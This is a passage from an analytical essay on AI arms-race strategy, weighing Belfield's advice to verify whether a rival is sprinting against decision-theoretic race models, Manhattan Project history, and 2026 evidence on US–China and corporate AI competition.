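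A government can start a programme under uncertainty and say in advance what evidence would make it stop. The historical record supports this lesson better than Belfield's own, because intelligence could not have revealed Germany's decision before mid-1942. Someone who agrees with Ruhl could also accept it. But by 1944 the bomb project had acquired other purposes, so somebody would have needed the power to enforce such a condition.

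Belfield thinks scientists have that power. He answered Rohin, the reader who objected that Szilárd and his colleagues had used theirs for the wrong purpose, partly by discussing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed a crash programme to build one. The government overruled them, and they kept working on the bomb. Ellsberg believed that the only person to leave was his own father, a factory designer, who kept his reason secret.

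This example is awkward for Belfield, because the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb and tested one in 1953. If the physicists had refused to take part, they would have held their country back in a real race. Rohin's objection therefore stands. Scientists can use their power to stop a false race, but they can also make their country lose a real one, and they need good information about the rival to know which they are doing.

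### What it is worth to know

The value of information and the strength of Ruhl's objection both depend on the stakes. The numbers in this example are invented and measure added risk, so lower is better.

| | Rival is sprinting | Rival is not sprinting |
|---|---|---|
| **Sprint** | 10 | 10 |
| **Hold back** | 40 | 0 |

If the chance of a rival sprint is *p*, holding back has an expected loss of 40*p*, compared with 10 for sprinting. Sprinting is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 25%. At 30%, for example, holding back has an expected loss of 12, so a government should sprint even though the rival probably isn't sprinting.

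Suppose the government could find out for certain whether the rival was sprinting before making its own decision. It would sprint in the 30% of cases where the rival was sprinting and lose nothing in the rest, for an expected loss of 3 units. Certain knowledge is therefore worth 7 units, most of the 10 lost in a sprint. This is a strong argument for Belfield's advice to check.

If the loss were 1,000 instead of 40, as it might be if the rival were Hitler, the threshold would fall to 1%. This illustrates Ruhl's objection that when losing would be that bad, it makes no sense to wait for high confidence that the rival is sprinting. But at a 30% chance, knowing whether the rival is sprinting would still be worth 7 units, because it would spare the government a pointless sprint most of the time. Ruhl's objection is to waiting, so the case for checking still holds.

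Checking can take time, though, and the delay might let a real rival win. If the chance of a rival sprint is 30% and the loss is 40, delaying a sprint to check is worthwhile unless the delay gives a real rival more than about a 58% chance of winning. If the loss is 1,000, that limit falls to about 2%. A government that believes the stakes are that high should start sprinting while it checks, and be ready to stop.

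This example's biggest omission is that a sprint may provoke the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Suppose that a sprint always provokes one in return, and that two sprints at once add 30 units of risk because both sides cut corners. With the original loss of 40, sprinting is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 75% chance that the rival would have sprinted anyway, up from 25%. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises only from 1% to 3%. Provocation is a strong reason for restraint at moderate stakes, but a weak one for people who think losing would be a catastrophe.

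The example also leaves out smaller programmes, the chance that a country sprints and loses anyway, and the uncertainty that always remains in evidence about a rival. It also adds up harms that fall on different people. An AI disaster could hurt everybody, while losing a race mainly hurts the loser, so a government that counts only the harm to its own citizens will sprint too readily.

### When knowing more is dangerous

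Belfield cites *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, to show that AI risk researchers worry about races. He does not mention the paper's most surprising result, which is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other.

In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than cutting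 back on safety does.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
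|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot** (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Milder rivals, skill matters little** (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just make its victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Full knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case among bitter rivals once skill matters enough.

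This appears to be bad news for Belfield's first lesson, but the result depends partly on leaving out luck. In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. In their version two states compete, and a state with performance *k*₁ (again, capability minus safety) beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

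e^(m*k*₁) / (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that races are safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. In their main illustration, sharing this knowledge stops being safer when decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6. At that level, a state that is even with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by lowering its safety level by 0.1.

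Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of the harm that hidden capabilities can do. The United States rushed because it thought it was far behind, and they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing its real strength. That supports Belfield, but the Americans kept building missiles after they learned the truth in 1961. The paper uses the space race to show that revealing capabilities can also do harm. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and was not in a hurry until Sputnik showed how close the two countries were. It launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases are only weak evidence for the paper's model, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

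Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. If AI follows the same course, sharing information about capabilities will be safer early in the race than near the end.

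Neither model contradicts Belfield directly, because both assume that every player is already racing and can choose only how careful to be. Belfield is mainly concerned with whether a rival is racing at all, while the models are about how close the rival is. Learning that no rival is racing should reduce the pressure to cut corners, but learning that a rival is racing and only slightly behind may increase it.

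In practice it is hard to get one kind of knowledge without the other. A government that counts a rival's data centres, or notices that the rival's researchers have stopped publishing, learns something about both whether the rival is trying and how far it has got. It cannot choose in advance which news it will get. Spying also tends to inform only one side, which neither model covers. If racing promotes secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, both kinds of knowledge will be harder to get later, which is another reason to look early.

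### If the rival is real

Belfield's warning seems to imply that a sprint would be reasonable if the rival were really sprinting. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would be self-defeating even then, at least if the goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start by assuming, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

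If that is true, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might disable its nuclear deterrent. The rival could attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. If it could steal the technology instead, it would have less reason to attack, but then the sprint would produce little lead.

A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of what it built. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. And even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. The United States could therefore lose its own democracy even if it won a race in the name of democracy.

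Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Grace's game has the same structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement with verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see.

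They accept, however, that if one country races, the other does better to race too. So even on their argument, a country needs to know what its rival is doing. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of its own, so it builds. If the chance that China would build one were below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

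The best reply to them is that their illustrative game understates the harm to a country that holds back alone. In the game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if there is more than an 11% chance that the other side will also hold back, which is why they think verification can be far from perfect. But they also say that being at an adversary's total mercy is a worst-case outcome for a state, and in the game that outcome is only one unit worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice only above about 93%, and verification would have to be very good.

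Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race would be nearly as bad as losing. If a mutual race were worth −90, the threshold would fall to about 56%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the race is, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Leaders who think the danger is small may believe that racing is better whatever the rival does, and reassuring them about the rival would then not stop them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest under certain conditions. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven.

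## Whether the United States and China are racing now

Belfield advised checking whether a rival is sprinting by looking at its government spending, its use of computing power, whether its researchers have gone quiet, and reports from spies and public sources. By those signs, China does not appear to be sprinting in late 2026. But its companies are close behind the American ones, and several of their leaders want to build AGI.

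### What the Chinese government says it wants

China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to become a world leader by 2030, and Transformer traces American fears of losing a race to that document. But later plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

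Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote about Chinese officials' views of AGI in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of the influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted it at all.

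A government would leave a secret project out of its published plans, so these documents cannot rule one out. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, but Americans who believe in a Chinese government sprint have no similar boast from Beijing to cite.

### Money, chips and researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, though the Chinese state does spend heavily on AI in general. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort that includes state-backed industrial policy, leading companies and a large scientific workforce. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment. Spread over five years, this would be about 0.14% a year of China's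 roughly 140 trillion yuan economy, or about a third of Belfield's benchmark for a sprint. Other state money would raise the total, perhaps above the benchmark, but the spending would still support a whole industry rather than a crash programme with one goal.

Computing power is probably the best test. Transformer considers centralising it necessary for a serious state-led AGI effort at scale, and found no concerted move by the government to do so. A very large cluster would be hard to hide from satellites, but a government could also give one company priority for chips and electricity without taking anything over, and outsiders might be slow to notice.

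The Chinese government has also not behaved as if it wanted every good chip immediately. In 2025 it summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to answer security concerns about its products. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) expected bans on government purchases to follow, along with a harder push for self-sufficiency. A country that thought AGI was two years away would be foolish to turn down the best chips on offer, though doing so would make sense for a country preparing for a long rivalry.

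Chinese researchers have not gone silent either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish models that anyone can download, and by 2025 these had set the world standard for open models, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. However, *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The state evidently considers these people valuable, but this is far from the silence Flyorov noticed in 1942.

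By this test, the United States looks more like it is racing than China does, since leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret. A Chinese analyst who took Belfield's advice might conclude that the United States had a crash programme, even though most of this secrecy is commercial. Silence is therefore a weaker sign of a crash programme in AI than it was in physics in 1940, when few researchers had a product to protect.

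In September 2026 three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", September 2026). Reuters reported in November 2026, in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...", that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

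Distillation is evidence that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up, but it is poor evidence that they are sprinting to get ahead, because copying a stronger model is mainly a way to follow it. If the official is right, some of China's speed comes from American progress, so an American sprint would also speed up the Chinese companies.

### Belfield's reassurances of 2022

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield reassured his readers with findings about chips, high-impact research and Chinese doctoral students in America.

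The American advantage in chips has shrunk but still matters. According to a speaker at a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that bans on advanced chips were the problem, not money. But UTS (2025) called Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to top American products. The United States has also given up some of its advantage. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration angered national security experts by resuming sales of certain Nvidia chips to China at about the time it published an AI Action Plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". The administration later allowed conditional sales of the H200, a more powerful chip.

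UTS found in May 2025 that the United States still led in the most-cited AI papers, while China published more papers overall and filed over 70% of the world's AI patents. The finding that most of the doctoral students stayed in America is less reassuring than it was, because even if it still holds, China has kept or trained enough researchers to build models close to the best.

### The case for staying ahead

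The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer counters that they invest far less than American companies. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison leaves out what a large company like Alibaba can spend from its own revenue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Chinese developers are instead racing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, partly because they lack chips.

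Chinese developers have less money, but they are not far behind. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 analysis from an Austrian institute for international affairs, notes that open models repeatedly catch up with the leading models within months, and the best open models are now Chinese. With so small a gap, China plausibly has a better than 10% chance of reaching AGI first. An American who fears an AGI gap may therefore be right, even though China's government is not sprinting to build AGI.

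In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis criticises the usual American strategy. He says it assumes that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so America should go as fast as it can and deny China chips. The US-China commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project fits this reasoning. The commission's claim that China was already racing was poorly supported, but anyone who believes the advantage would be permanent has reason to race as long as China could catch up.

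This is roughly the position of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) was widely read. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI eventually, and wanted the United States to be well ahead by then. He thought the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe, for example by spending extra months on alignment at the critical time, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Evidence that China is not sprinting today does not refute his argument.

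Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. They argue that his plan requires China to let the United States build superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable consequences. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, in which the current administration has shown little interest. One could add that a lead of a few months would leave little time for that work.

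They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has consistently raced, since it keeps loosening its chip controls. They worry that talk of a race could push China into one.

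This conclusion is probably right, but it rests on less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. The publications rely largely on articles from 2025 for China's behaviour, and on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the Wire China article and the study described below, for the origin of the race narrative. They do cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. These sources might not reflect any decision Beijing took in the second half of 2026, when AI models improved a great deal.

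Other Americans mean something different by a race. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that other countries will adopt cheap Chinese models and turn towards Beijing. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. China is plainly competing in a race of this kind, and the AI+ Initiative is part of its effort. But competition for customers does not justify a crash programme to build AGI, and calling both a race can make evidence of commercial competition sound like evidence of a race to AGI.

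### Who spread the race narrative

On 28 April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released *When the chips are down*, a study of how American technology companies had spread the race narrative. They traced what the companies and their investors had said about China in public sources such as newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and what the companies and investors had asked for. One of the four set out much of this material in the Transformer article.

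The earliest example involving AGI resembles what Belfield feared. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Companies have since used China to argue for different things. Palantir and Scale AI wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to support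 every proposal, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning in those comments that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

The study shows who told the story and what they stood to gain, but not how much they changed policy, because officials had their own reasons to fear China. Axios reporters found that members of the Biden administration talked about beating China even more bluntly in private than in public, which suggests that they meant it. A claim can also be true even if people profit from making it. The researchers have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded some of the think tanks in the story, as the article discloses.

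Belfield expected the call for a sprint to come from conscientious experts. The people in this study are mostly executives and investors, and their nearest precedent is the Air Force, which gave high estimates of Soviet missiles.

### The race between companies

Belfield imagined a government spending about $84 billion a year on AGI. Private companies now spend far more than that on AI infrastructure. Fortune reported in October 2026, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, or about 2.3% of US GDP if GDP is about $32 trillion. That is nearly six times the share the Manhattan Project took in its peak year.

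Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing and running existing AI products rather than developing AGI, and some pays for data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses. But Belfield's benchmark of 0.4% of GDP would now be $128 billion, and the four companies exceed that without any government programme if more than about 17% of their spending serves the development of AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. This limits what Belfield's main advice can achieve. Proof that China was not sprinting would have removed the stated reason for a state project, but OpenAI would still fear Google and Anthropic. A false belief about China can still do harm, because companies use it to argue against rules that would slow all of them down. The mistake Belfield warned of could then lead a government to leave an existing race unrestrained,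 instead of starting a new one.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is close to Belfield's lesson that experts should not give up their power, although a request is milder than the resignations he had in mind. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that slowing down is difficult because it requires collective action with China, which the race narrative presents as the opponent to beat. In September President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for a slowdown.

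In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were weighing official discussions about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the Americans. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In July the two sides did discuss distillation, but that argument about copying was still far from a negotiation over how fast to build AI. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

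### Belfield's proposal for an allied project

In a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield himself proposed a large project by the United States and its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions for governing the most advanced AI. Governments would regulate the largest training runs at home. An international agency would monitor those rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear energy. Countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would together train the most advanced models on the path to AGI.

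He calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", because the technology has military uses and the risk of theft is too high. He then ranks three Western alternatives, with 1 as the best:

| | Private companies | US government alone | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Secure against theft** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Safe** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Avoids provoking a race** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
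| **Peaceful** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Hard to misuse** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Feasible** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks a purely national project worst for provoking rivals and risking conflict, which is consistent with the essay. He thinks an allied project would frighten China less, because an American president could hardly persuade a dozen governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than settle it. Beijing might well see an alliance that controls the world's best chips as more threatening than one country.

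The essay named a project by the United States and close allies as one of the most likely forms of a mistaken sprint. Belfield compares the cost of a future cluster with the $400 billion he gives for developing the F-35 fighter. Spread over three years, that would be about $133 billion a year, or just over 0.4% of current US GDP, which is large enough that the project could be a sprint, though allies and companies would share the cost.

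Belfield argues for an allied project because somebody in the West will build advanced AI systems anyway, and a project with a clear lead would face less pressure to cut corners. He does not claim that China is sprinting. He also expected the cost to outgrow what companies could comfortably pay, but their spending in 2026 has weakened that argument.

The project would grow in five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot and order the chips.
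2. They train one advanced model.
3. If that goes well, they build a larger cluster for each new generation, every one to two years.
4. They bring in the remaining private and national projects, by selling the newest chips to the allied project first or exclusively.
5. They make agreements with adversaries, with monitoring like that of nuclear arms control.

Phases 2 and 3 improve on the Manhattan Project because they give the members regular chances to stop. The order of the last two phases is harder to reconcile with the essay. China would watch its rivals merge their efforts while chip controls kept it from competing, and formal agreements would come only afterwards. Belfield suggests that the project could reassure China along the way, for example by sharing edited risk assessments. He writes that a rival that could not win a race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement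 or threaten escalating coercion. But a rival only months behind may join the race because it thinks it can win.

Secrecy causes a similar problem. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms and submit to intrusive vetting to keep out spies. Belfield cites the missile gap as a warning that secrecy can hide mistakes. He recommends protection for whistleblowers, oversight by Congress and the courts, and a culture of debate "like 1950s RAND". RAND is an odd model because, by his own account, its analysts argued fiercely about other questions but did not debate whether the missile gap was real.

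The plan also has no step for finding out what China is doing. The members decide whether to build the next cluster based on how well the last one went. They could easily add the essay's test to that decision and ask every year or two whether a rival is sprinting.
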